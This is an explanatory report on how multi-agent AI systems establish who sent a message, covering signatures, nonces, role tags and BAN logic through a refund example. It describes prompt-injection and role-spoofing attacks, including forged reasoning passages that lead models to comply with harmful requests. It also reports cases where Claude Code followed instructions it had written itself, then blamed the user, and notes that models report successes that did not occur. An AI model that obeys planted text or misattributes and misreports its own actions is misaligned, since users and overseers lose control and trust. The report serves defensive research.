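# Establishing Who Said What Among Cooperating AI Agents

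## What does it mean to establish who said something?

When several AI agents work on a task together, each acts on messages from the others. Before an agent acts on a message, the system has to establish who sent it, whether it was altered on the way, and how much weight to give what the sender says. Engineers have faced the same problem with ordinary programs for half a century and have good tools for it. Language models make it harder because they process everything they read as a single sequence of text, whoever wrote it.

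In this report, an agent is a language model together with its harness, the ordinary program that runs the model. The model only turns text into more text. The harness does everything else, including building the model's input, executing the tool calls the model writes, and carrying the agent's messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that hand work and results to one another.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for one such system, describes a lead agent that starts several teammates and divides a programming job among them. Each teammate has its own context, meaning all the text a model reads before it produces its next output, and this context does not include the lead's conversation. Agents therefore learn about each other's work from their starting instructions, shared files and messages. Every agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's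 disk, and other agents send it messages by writing entries into that file. The harness drops entries in the wrong format and delivers the rest, which may include dishonest ones.

### One text from many sources

The harness merges each message with the rest of the model's input before the model reads it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model reads as one continuous stream of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The stream includes the developer's instructions, the user's requests, any web pages the agent has fetched, and the model's own earlier reasoning.

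The harness marks the boundaries with role tags, short markers that record what kind of source each stretch of text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, has five roles: system (OpenAI), developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (a program's output). The roles are ranked, so a system message overrides a developer's, and a developer's overrides a user's. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. How well models perceive the tags is an empirical question.

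The application sets each message's role and the model has no control over it, so a role tag is only as accurate as the code that attached it. OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated, and the user role also serves as a catch-all for data that a developer wants the model to see. None of the five roles is meant for messages from other agents, so the harness has to give such a message one of them anyway and state in the text where it came from.

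According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, when one Claude Code session (a separate running conversation with the model) writes to another, the harness gives the receiving model the sender's name and a notice that the message came from another session, not the user. Such a message never counts as the user's consent. The name doesn't always identify the exact writer. If a subagent (a helper the session started) wrote the message, it arrives under the session's name, and the subagent's identity appears in the text.

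### The refund on order 81

A customer-support agent sends a payments agent this message: the manager, Alice, approved a $120 refund on order 81. The payments agent has the means to pay. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, uses nearly the same case to motivate a protocol in which messages carry their own evidence, because the receiver otherwise has nothing but the sender's word. That word hides at least six questions:

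- Who sent the message?
- Did anyone alter it on the way?
- Is it fresh, or a copy of an old one?
- Who first made the claim that it passes on?
- Did that party have the authority to make it?
- Is the claim true?

Answering yes to one of these questions does little to answer the others. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, treats the sender's identity and the integrity of the content as distinct properties. For example, the support agent may really have written to the payments agent about a $12 refund, but somebody with access to the queue may have changed the amount to $120.

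A message is fresh if it was produced recently and is not a replay. If the payments agent paid this refund last Tuesday, last Tuesday's message is still genuine and unaltered today, but acting on it again would cost another $120. For freshness, Ghosh asks that a receiver act on each message at most once, and only if the message is addressed to that receiver.

The sender of a claim is often not its source. Here the support agent sends the claim and Alice is its supposed source. In a longer chain, the claim might pass through a triage agent and a summarising agent before reaching the support agent. *Message provenance* is the record of who originated a message and who passed it on. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that without this record, agents further down the chain have trouble distinguishing content that a sender inherited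 from content that the sender added. For example, an agent that receives "Alice approved it" might not be able to tell whether Alice made that decision or the summarising agent guessed that she did.

Alice may have made a decision without having the authority to make it. She may manage another department, or her limit may be $100. Security researchers use the word *jurisdiction* for a principal's standing as an authority on a given matter. A principal is any party to which one can attribute a statement, whether a person, a program, an agent or a cryptographic key. Alice may also have granted some of her authority to the support agent, which is called *delegation* and comes with limits. In Ghosh's version, Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81, for one hour, and the agent may not pass that permission on. An approval also covers only what the approver saw. If Alice approved $5 and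 the message asks for $50, her approval does not support the request.

Truth is the hardest of the six to check from inside a conversation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, start from a $100 reimbursement that the authoritative record shows as not approved. An authorized signer can still sign a claim that it was approved, and the proof will pass. They add that a freshness check covers the timing of the proof, not whether the claim is still true. Alice may have approved the reimbursement at nine and withdrawn her approval at ten. A message sent at five past ten saying that she approved it is recent and accurately reports what happened at nine, but her approval no longer stands.

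Approvals are easier to verify than other claims because a refund becomes approved when the right person says it is. To verify an approval, we mostly need to establish who gave it and whether she had the authority to. Alice's saying that a parcel is damaged doesn't make it damaged, so somebody has to look at the parcel.

### Hashes, keys and nonces

Four cryptographic tools are relevant to these questions, and all of them work on the exact characters of a message, regardless of its meaning.

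A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, called a digest, such that finding a second text with the same digest is infeasible. Comparing digests shows whether two texts differ but not who wrote them, since anyone can compute a digest, including someone who has altered the message.

A message authentication code relies on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. A match means that someone with the key produced exactly this text. If only two agents hold the key, the receiver can conclude that the other agent wrote the message, because it knows it did not write the message itself. It cannot prove this to an outsider, however, because either agent could have made the code. If ten agents share the key, a match shows only that the sender is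 one of the ten. Sharing keys widely is risky for encryption too. AWS warns that when all agents use a single encryption key, one leak affects every message between them.

Digital signatures avoid the need to share a secret key. Each signer keeps its private key secret and can give the matching public key to everyone. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the signer hashes the message, computes a signature from the resulting digest and the private key, and sends the message and signature together. The receiver hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the result against the signature.

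A toy example with small numbers shows the mechanism. Alice's approval software has the private key 7, her public key is 3, and both sides work with remainders after division by 33. They add the amount to the order number and keep the remainder, as a stand-in for a hash function.

1. The software computes the digest: 120 + 81 = 201, which leaves 3.
2. It signs by raising the digest to the power of the private key: 3⁷ = 2187, which leaves 9. The signature is 9.
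3. The payments agent's harness receives the message and the signature. It computes the digest for itself and gets 3.
4. It raises the signature to the power of the public key: 9³ = 729, which leaves 3. The two values agree, and the harness accepts the signature.

If a relay had changed the amount to $180, the harness would have computed a digest of 30 and rejected the message. This toy example is not secure, though. A refund of $153 also gives a digest of 3 and would pass, and anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions. The scheme here is RSA, one of three that NIST approves, and in practice it uses numbers hundreds of digits long.

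The signature check links a message to a key, but the receiver has to learn from another source that the key is Alice's. The scheme also depends on the private key staying private, so it must be kept in a program outside the model.

The toy doesn't prevent replays, since the same message and its signature, 9, will pass the check again tomorrow. Protocols prevent them with a nonce, a value that occurs only once. NIST's glossary entry for *nonce* describes a challenge in which one party makes up a random value and the other encrypts it with a secret key they share and sends it back. A recorded answer to an earlier challenge is useless because nobody could have predicted the new value. With signatures, the payments agent's harness would issue the challenge and require the signed message to include it. Ghosh's protocol avoids the extra round trip by having a program that the agent does not control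 add a nonce and a timestamp to each message before signing it. The receiver records what it has already accepted, and that record has to survive a restart, or a refund request accepted before the restart could be accepted again. The signature also has to cover the nonce and the recipient's name. Otherwise a thief could swap in a new nonce, or send a message meant for the payments agent to a second payments agent.

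### How attribution goes wrong

In the simplest failure, an outsider who can write to the payments agent's mailbox or queue leaves a payment request that names the support agent as its sender. If the harness relies on that name, the payment goes through. Encrypting the connection between the agents does not prevent this. AWS explains that the protection ends when a message reaches a queue, and that a change made between delivery and reading goes undetected. A signature on the message itself exposes both the forgery and the change.

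A relay can do the same damage without malice. Alice writes that a $120 refund on order 81 "looks fine to me if the warehouse confirms", and an agent that summarizes the day's messages passes this on as an approval, without the condition. Alice signed her original words, so her signature does not match the summary. The relay can either forward the original with its summary or sign the summary and become the speaker. Zhu and colleagues separate these two roles, so a relay may deliver a signed approval without being entitled to sign one.

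In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine message about order 81 and sends it again. Every word is authentic, so a receiver that checks only the signature will accept the message each time it arrives. Nonces and timestamps prevent this.

They do not help when the support agent itself is the problem. Suppose a customer's email contains a line, made to look like an internal note, saying that Alice has approved a refund of $120 on order 81. The support agent's model takes the line for a trusted statement or instruction. If it takes it for an instruction, this is *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an order from a trusted one. The support agent then tells the payments agent, under its own name, that Alice approved the refund. The message comes from the support agent, nobody has altered it, and it is seconds old. In Ghosh's words, "A lying agent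 that signs with its own key signs its own lie." False reports can also occur without an attacker, since models also report successes that did not occur. The payments agent can do better only by checking whether Alice gave the approval, or by giving less weight to what the support agent relays. Claude Code's auto mode, made by Anthropic, takes the second approach. Its classifier treats an approval reported by another agent as untrusted input, not as confirmation from the user.

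Finally, a message can reach the harness intact and still be mislabeled when the harness passes it to the model. For example, if the payments agent's harness puts a customer's email under the user tag, the model reads the customer's wishes as its employer's. Signatures don't prevent this, because the harness checks them and then passes on plain text, leaving the model only the label to identify the sender.

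Something close to this happens in practice, even without a second agent or an attacker. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Claude wrote a message to itself and took it for the user's. In one, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval. Edward James Young reports on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs on its own, produced messages beginning with "Human:" and then followed the instructions in them. A commenter there quotes an invented user message, "Yes, please commit". In that case the user objected, and Claude agreed that the words were not the user's and dropped the matter.

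Dwyer blames the harness for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Some readers doubted this because people had seen similar errors with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT. These anecdotes don't settle the question, but the stored conversation could, because it would show any wrong tag the harness attached. A programmer could then correct the harness's code, though this would not fix the error if the model confused the speakers despite correct tags.

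### Before the payment and after it

The question of who said what can arise before a payment or after it. Before paying, the payments agent's harness has to decide quickly, using evidence that came with the message or that it can fetch, and it can refuse. After a wrong payment, an investigator has days, can read every agent's logs and can telephone Alice, but the money has gone and the answer depends on records that may have been lost or changed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents did, found that the published descriptions of the systems it covers do not establish that those systems keep tamper-evident records, in which any later change would show.

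Asking an agent who said something is a poor way to establish it. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Claude for the five worst typos in a draft. Claude found them, wrote itself an instruction to leave them in and deploy, and published the article. When Dwyer asked about it, Claude replied "Ha, no that was your message!", wrongly attributing its own instruction to him.

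A check that is good enough before the payment may not help an auditor afterwards. A message authentication code can satisfy the payments agent that the support agent sent the request, but the payments agent could have computed the same code, so the auditor can't use it to tell which of the two wrote the message. A signature can show which agent wrote it, if the private key stayed secret and somebody kept the signed message.

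## Can a language model tell who is speaking from the text it reads?

When the payments agent's model reads that Alice approved a refund, it has only the text and the role tags the harness put around it. The tags work as a security boundary only if the model tracks which tag each passage is under and gives the passage the weight that tag calls for. Models often fail at both because wording and layout also affect how they treat a passage.

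### How role tags are supposed to work

The markers between messages are special tokens that the harness inserts only at real message boundaries. If a web page contains the same characters, the harness converts them into ordinary text tokens, so an outsider can write something that looks like a marker but cannot produce a real one. To find the role of any passage, a model only needs to look back to the last real marker and read the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, proved that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can do this with only two layers, while current models have dozens.

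Models also need training to rank the roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposed that when two instructions conflict, a model should defer to the more privileged one. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the training examples taught models to carry out lower-priority requests compatible with the higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflicted.

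If a model with this training obeys a command hidden in a web page, its behaviour doesn't show whether it mistook the command for the user's or recognised it as web text and obeyed it anyway.

### Measuring the role inside the model

Ye and colleagues looked for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They built *role probes*, simple classifiers that use these activations to assign a probability to each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers.

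Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe because text under the user tag also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to detect the style instead of the tag. The researchers instead wrapped each passage of web text in all five tags in turn. Only the tags differed, so the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations.

They then tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The conversation included the model's own reasoning, and they measured how strongly that reasoning registered as chain of thought under three conditions:

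| Tags on the conversation | Average probability of "chain of thought" for the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe was not giving everything a high score. In the last condition, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text, even though every tag marked it as the user's.

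Although the probes had learned only from tags, they still responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that being tagged as reasoning and sounding like reasoning produce the same internal signal, and that style dominates when the two conflict. They call this *role confusion*. It also appeared when they ran 200 real conversations through four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages under the tool tag, the messages still scored 76–88% as user text and never above 20% as tool output. For the system role, position mattered more than style. The later text came in the input, the less it registered as a system message, and adding real system tags made no difference.

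The exact percentages depend on how one trains the probe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the method to detect attacks and got scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Edelman and colleagues also found the original kind of probe inconsistent as a detector, and got much better results by training on whole conversations instead of single messages.

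### From confusion to action

To test whether role confusion changes what models do, Ye and colleagues had a second model forge a passage in the target model's reasoning style that argued for complying with a harmful request, and they added it to the user's message. Six OpenAI models that refused nearly all such requests without the forged passage complied with about 60% when it was included. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, as absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the passages to keep the argument but remove the style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

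They also tested agents that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but framed it in 212 ways, some of which simply stated that the user had written it. Over 1,000 trials, they scored how strongly the command registered as user text and compared the scores with how often the agent obeyed. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by score.

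The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the style and kept the argument. The framings in the 1,000 trials may differ in other ways that affect obedience, though the score predicted success even among framings that claimed the same source.

Misperception may not be the whole explanation, because a model can register an attack and still comply. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examines five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could tell from the early layers whether the input contained an attack, but altering activations before layer 19 had almost no effect on whether the model complied. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a similar gap in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the role is readable at layers too early for changes along the same internal direction to have much effect on which tool the model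 picks. The replacement activations in this experiment came from prompts that called for a different tool, so it does not isolate the effect of the role.

Models also misrank sources when nobody is attacking them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction arrived. In tasks about choosing tools and writing files, they compared an operator's policy at the start of the real system message with the same words at the start of a user message, where a written label marked them. Models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations tested. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first 72–95% of the time. At most 3% of the replies mentioned a conflict, so a reader of the output would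 rarely learn about it.

### Newer models and imitation markers

Probes need access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Edelman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the models directly. In their "Who Said What" test, they quote a few words from a conversation and ask whether the message containing them was a tool result. One version of the test pastes several real messages into a single tool result without any markers, so that only the content is misleading. The other uses random web text, which gives no clue about the speaker, and surrounds it with imitation markers.

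The models relied on different cues. Content hardly ever misled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The results depend on the wording of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model. The researchers built a set of office and household tasks in which a tool's output contained a second task, disguised as a request from the user. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Claude models, including Opus 5, carried out the second task in more than 98% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5%. Many of the planted tasks in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, are ones a model might refuse no matter who asked, so the researchers also measured how often each model did them for the real user. Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of them when the user asked and 29.7% when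 the request came from a tool, a difference within the margin of error.

The harness in these tests made the attack easier by passing on the tool's output without neutralising formatting characters. When it did neutralise them, GPT-5.4 still obeyed planted requests 83–87% as often as the user's. The attack on Opus 5 failed when the output was formatted as YAML, but with JSON it succeeded 84% as often as a real request. Careful formatting by the harness can make imitation harder, but it does not reliably prevent it alone.

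### What a peer's name is worth

Messages between agents are even harder to attribute. No role tag identifies a peer, so even a model that read every tag correctly would have to rely on a name in the text, and anyone whose words reach the context can write any name.

A payments agent's harness might put the line "Message from support agent" above each message from the support agent. A triage agent could include the same line halfway through its own message, followed by an approval for the refund on order 81. The harness can identify this as one message from the triage agent, but the model's input contains two headers that look alike, and no special token distinguishes the real one. Edelman and colleagues tested confusion between roles, not between peers, but models that mistake imitation markers for real ones, even when real ones are available, are unlikely to do better without any.

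The role a harness assigns to a message also affects how much influence the message has. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text under a privileged tag more influence, even when the training data isn't meant to do this, because the assistant does what the system prompt asks in most recorded conversations. A harness that puts peer messages under the user tag therefore gives every peer some of the user's influence. Names in the text can also affect a model's choices. In one run described in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent voted for another because both were labelled "Gemma", although the label was false for both.

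*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether systems keep track of who said what in a long group conversation. It uses generated workplace discussions among simulated people, with questions whose answers can depend on the speaker or the person asking. For example, "token" may mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for a simple keyword search.

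Those scores would probably be higher on ordinary questions, since the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system had failed. The errors may also come from how the systems stored and retrieved the messages, before any model read them. The simulated colleagues did not try to impersonate one another, as a hostile agent might.

### Does a model recognise its own words?

The payments agent also reads its own earlier messages. If somebody planted an assistant message saying that the agent had already confirmed Alice's approval, the model would need to detect that it hadn't written that message.

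Studies disagree about how well models can tell who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most rarely identified any text as their own. When asked which of the ten had written a passage, the models answered with accuracy close to chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work with mixed results, including one study in which models could learn to recognise their own text very well and another in which they just picked the answer that seemed best. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model predicts the next word with more certainty after its own text than after another model's, even when both play the same character. Models therefore carry some internal trace of authorship, but a model could still answer badly when asked who wrote a passage.

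In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect text planted in its side of a conversation. They found questions on which the model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite. They then asked the model whether any of its messages had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the most effective prompting they tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

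Opus 4.5 relied partly on accidental clues. In one set of transcripts, it cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. Other models' answers depended on whether the work had gone well. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful coding attempts as its own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything in the coding transcripts, including most of its own successes. A payments agent that looked for such clues might miss a careful forgery and reject its own records.

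Dwyer and Young describe the opposite mistake, in which Claude takes its own words for the user's. Role confusion would explain it, since a model could mistake a sentence in its own turn for the user's if it sounds like a user's order. Their anecdotes cannot confirm this explanation, because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations. Agents can also lose track of their own part in a conversation. *Echoing* (2025) reports such failures when agents talk to each other, and finds that the agents rarely check in their written reasoning whether they are still playing their assigned role.

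Asking a model who wrote something is also insecure, because planted text can influence the answer. Edelman and colleagues asked two open-weight models about planted text that had fooled them. Both wrongly answered that it was not tool output, which reveals the confusion to anyone who knows the true source. But when the planted text also included instructions for answering questions about sources, the answers revealed the confusion in none of the cases for one model and in 25% for the other.

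### Can training fix the problem?

OpenAI has evidence that training helps. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles, generating new attacks as training went on. The model's average score for respecting the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeded would be about 52%.

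Whether the gains extend to new attacks depends on what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues argue that models mostly memorise what known attacks look like and do not get better at perceiving roles. Edelman and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against misleading content and the other against imitation markers. The table gives their accuracy on attacks that were not in the training data:

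| Type of attack | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A smaller experiment by Edelman and colleagues suggests why. In ordinary conversations, the content, the layout and the real markers all indicate the same speaker, so a model can identify the speaker from any one of them. The researchers trained two-layer models from scratch, and the models first relied on content. Training against misleading content made the models rely on layout, but they still treated imitation markers as real ones.

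They trained the two Qwen copies separately, so it is unclear how well a model trained on both kinds of attack would do. They accept that such training may eliminate the attacks they studied, but doubt that more examples would guarantee a robust way to tell roles apart.

A ranking of sources is also too crude for a team of agents. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier published methods stop at three or four levels, and extends this to five. But no single ranking works if a warehouse agent is the authority on whether a parcel came back, Alice is the authority on refunds, and neither has a say in the other's area.

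### Can a different architecture fix it?

Other researchers give the model the source of each token as a separate signal, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the text. In a standard model, each token enters as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is the same whoever wrote the token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual embeddings for instructions but rotates those for data. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves all the information in the embedding and makes data distinguishable from instructions, starting at the first layer. The harness decides which tokens to rotate, and the wording of an email can't change that.

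They applied this to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters without training them on any attacks. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of planted instructions and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them, barely improved on ordinary markers.

In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further by giving each role its own channel instead of putting all roles in a single sequence. The model reads all the input channels at once at each step. Again without training on attacks, this cut the success rate of one type of planted instruction from 76% to 42% in one model and from 81% to 42% in another. On Gandalf, a test in which an attacker tries repeatedly to extract a secret, attacks still succeeded about 96% of the time.

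*Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which also supplies the source as an explicit signal, reports more encouraging results. The researchers optimised two kinds of attack against their own version of Llama-3-8B with full knowledge of its weights, and the design still cut the attacks' success rates by more than a factor of ten. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) proposes marking retrieved text as "do not execute" at every layer except the first.

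These designs weaken one argument that the problem is permanent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because language models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. An architecture can supply that distinction, but the model still has to read the data to do its job, and it may still act on what it reads. *LTBD* (2026), which trains only the markers around trusted and untrusted text, starts from the premise that separating the two does not by itself make a model respect the boundary. Most of the evidence for new architectures also comes from small models. Edelman and colleagues add that the studies of role embeddings and separate channels they reviewed did not test imitation markers.

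A harness can also use the distinction to detect confusion, by comparing each message's true role with the role a probe decodes from the model's activations. Edelman and colleagues caught more than 99% of successful impersonations in two open-weight models, with no false alarms, using probes trained on conversations made of random tokens. This method requires access to the activations. It also wouldn't catch one peer posing as another if the harness gives both the same role, because the decoded role would match the forged message's true role.

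Separating instructions from data has the same limit. It could stop the payments agent from obeying a command hidden in a customer's email, but the support agent's report that Alice approved $120 would still reach the model as data, and the agent would still have to decide whether to pay. Ordinary code can restrict which payments are possible, whatever the model outputs. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), the text-based defence stopped 94% of planted instructions at first and 87% after attackers adapted to the defences. The system controlled authorisation outside the text, and all 12 of the attackers' attempts to authorise an action failed.

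## What must a receiver know before it can conclude that a sender said something?

Before ordinary code can decide whether the payments agent may pay, a programmer has to specify what counts as evidence. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990) developed a small set of rules for this, known as BAN logic. They wrote it to analyse authentication protocols, short exchanges of messages that let two computers establish that they are talking to each other and not to an intruder. Such a protocol may have only three or four messages, but most published protocols contained security flaws or unnecessary steps. Using the logic, a designer writes down what each party assumes at the start and derives what it may conclude from each message.

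### Terms and rules

BAN logic has a small vocabulary with fixed meanings. P and Q are any two principals, and X is any statement.

- *P believes X*: P may act as though X is true.
- *P sees X*: P has received a message containing X and can read and repeat it.
- *P said X*: at some time, perhaps long ago, P sent a message containing X, and P believed X at that time.
- *P controls X*: P has jurisdiction over X, so others should trust P on this matter.
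- *fresh(X)*: nobody sent X in any message before the current run of the protocol.

Here, a program "believes" that a refund is approved if its rules allow it to proceed on that basis. In the refund example, the relevant beliefs are those of the payments agent's harness, because the harness runs the checks and can withhold the payment. The model may read the same message and accept it as true, but the derivation does not use the model's judgment.

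Most of the reasoning uses three rules. In the table, {X}K⁻¹ means X signed with the private key that matches the public key K, and ⊢ means "therefore".

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Message meaning | If P believes that K is Q's public key and sees X signed with the matching private key, P may believe that Q once said X. | P believes (K is Q's key), P sees {X}K⁻¹ ⊢ P believes (Q said X) |
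| Nonce verification | If P also believes that X is fresh, P may believe that Q still believes X. | P believes fresh(X), P believes (Q said X) ⊢ P believes (Q believes X) |
| Jurisdiction | If P believes that Q is an authority on X and that Q believes X, P may believe X. | P believes (Q controls X), P believes (Q believes X) ⊢ P believes X |

Minor rules handle messages with several parts. For example, if one part of a message is fresh, the whole message is fresh, because nobody could have sent the whole message before that part existed.

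### The refund, line by line

Let P be the payments agent's harness, K the public key P has on file for Alice, and N a nonce P has just issued. Let R be the statement "the $120 refund on order 81 is approved". Alice's approval software signs R and N together and sends them to P.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P believes K is Alice's public key | Premise |
| 2 | P believes fresh(N) | Premise: P has just made N up |
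| 3 | P believes Alice controls R | Premise |
| 4 | P sees {R, N}K⁻¹ | The message arrives |
| 5 | P believes Alice said (R, N) | Lines 1 and 4, message meaning |
| 6 | P believes fresh(R, N) | Line 2: one part is fresh |
| 7 | P believes Alice believes (R, N) | Lines 5 and 6, nonce verification |
| 8 | P believes Alice believes R | Part of line 7 |
| 9 | P believes R | Lines 3 and 8, jurisdiction |

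The harness concludes separately that Alice gave the approval (line 5), that she still holds to it (line 8), and that it stands (line 9). In practice, the programmer would make line 3 more general, for example by stating that Alice controls every statement approving a refund of up to $200. BAN logic allows this, and the harness then fills in the order number, 81, and the amount, $120.

A valid derivation does not show that the refund is approved. Bleeker and Meertens, in *A semantics for BAN logic*, proved that if the parties' initial beliefs are right, so are the conclusions they draw from them. They also point out that the parties' beliefs may all be wrong, so someone has to compare them with the world outside the protocol. If the harness has the wrong key on file for Alice, it can follow every rule and still pay the refund to a thief.

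### Removing one premise at a time

If the harness does not know whose key K is, the derivation stops at line 4, and the harness can conclude only that somebody signed the message. An attacker can generate a key pair, call the public key "Alice's key", and sign an approval that passes the mathematical check.

The harness can use the same three rules to establish who owns a key. Burrows and colleagues analysed a public-key protocol by Needham and Schroeder in which a certification authority signs statements, called certificates, about who owns which key. A party accepts a certificate because it already has the authority's public key and believes that the authority controls statements of this kind. A company directory could certify Alice's key, but the payments agent's harness would still need the directory's own key, and eventually it has to rely on a key that somebody installed.

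The analysis also exposed a weakness in the protocol. Each party had to assume that the certificates were fresh, although nothing in them showed it. If someone stole Alice's private key and she replaced it, the thief could replay the old certificate and sign as Alice. Burrows and colleagues proposed adding timestamps, but their analysis missed another attack on the protocol that was discovered later.

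Without the freshness premise, the derivation stops at line 5. Alice approved the refund at some time, but the message may be a replay. A nonce has to be in the right place to prevent this. A draft of X.509, a standard for signed communication, included a protocol in which Alice sends a signed message with a timestamp, the receiver answers with a nonce, and Alice signs the nonce and returns it. The draft suggested that the receiver need not check the timestamp. Burrows and colleagues showed how an intruder could exploit this:

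1. The intruder sends the receiver an old message from Alice.
2. The receiver answers with a new nonce, thinking that it is talking to Alice.
3. The intruder gets Alice to start an exchange with the intruder, and gives her the same nonce.
4. Alice signs the nonce, and the intruder forwards her signature to the receiver.

The receiver now has an old message and a new signature, both from Alice, but she did not send them as part of the same conversation. Adding the receiver's name to Alice's last message fixed this. In the refund derivation, Alice signs the approval and the nonce together, so an intruder cannot attach a new nonce to an old approval.

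A timestamp can replace the nonce if the clocks agree, but clocks are never exactly synchronised, so the receiver also has to check for replays among the messages it accepts as recent. Burrows and colleagues found that implementations of Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, did not always do this.

Finally, suppose the harness has no premise about Alice's jurisdiction. It can reach line 8 and conclude that Alice currently approves of the refund, but not that her approval counts. Company policy determines jurisdiction, so better cryptography cannot help, and an attacker who can edit the policy file doesn't need to forge anything.

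Even with all three premises, "still believes" holds only under an assumption about time. The logic divides time into the past and the present, which begins with the current run of the protocol, and assumes that beliefs do not change during the present. That is reasonable for an exchange that lasts a second, but not for an agent task that takes hours. The harness could guard against a change in belief by requesting a new signed approval just before it pays and treating that request as a new run.

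### From text to statements

The rules apply to statements such as R, but computers exchange strings of bits, so an analyst first has to rewrite each message as the statement it conveys. Burrows and colleagues call this idealising the protocol. For example, a server might send Alice's computer a package containing a timestamp, a colleague's name and a key. The idealised message is the statement that the key is good for communication between Alice and the colleague. As a guideline, an analyst may read a message as X if anyone who receives it can deduce that the sender must have believed X when sending it.

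Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, say that this translation is usually easy, but warn that the results of an analysis depend on it. It is easy if Alice's software sends an approval with fixed fields for the order, the amount and the decision. It is harder if Alice writes that the refund "looks fine to me if the warehouse confirms". One analyst might translate this as R and another as "R, if the warehouse confirms", and the rules would accept either. If a language model does the translating, the signature proves that Alice wrote the sentence, but the harness relies on the model's translation to conclude that it means R. Using fixed fields for important approvals avoids this problem.

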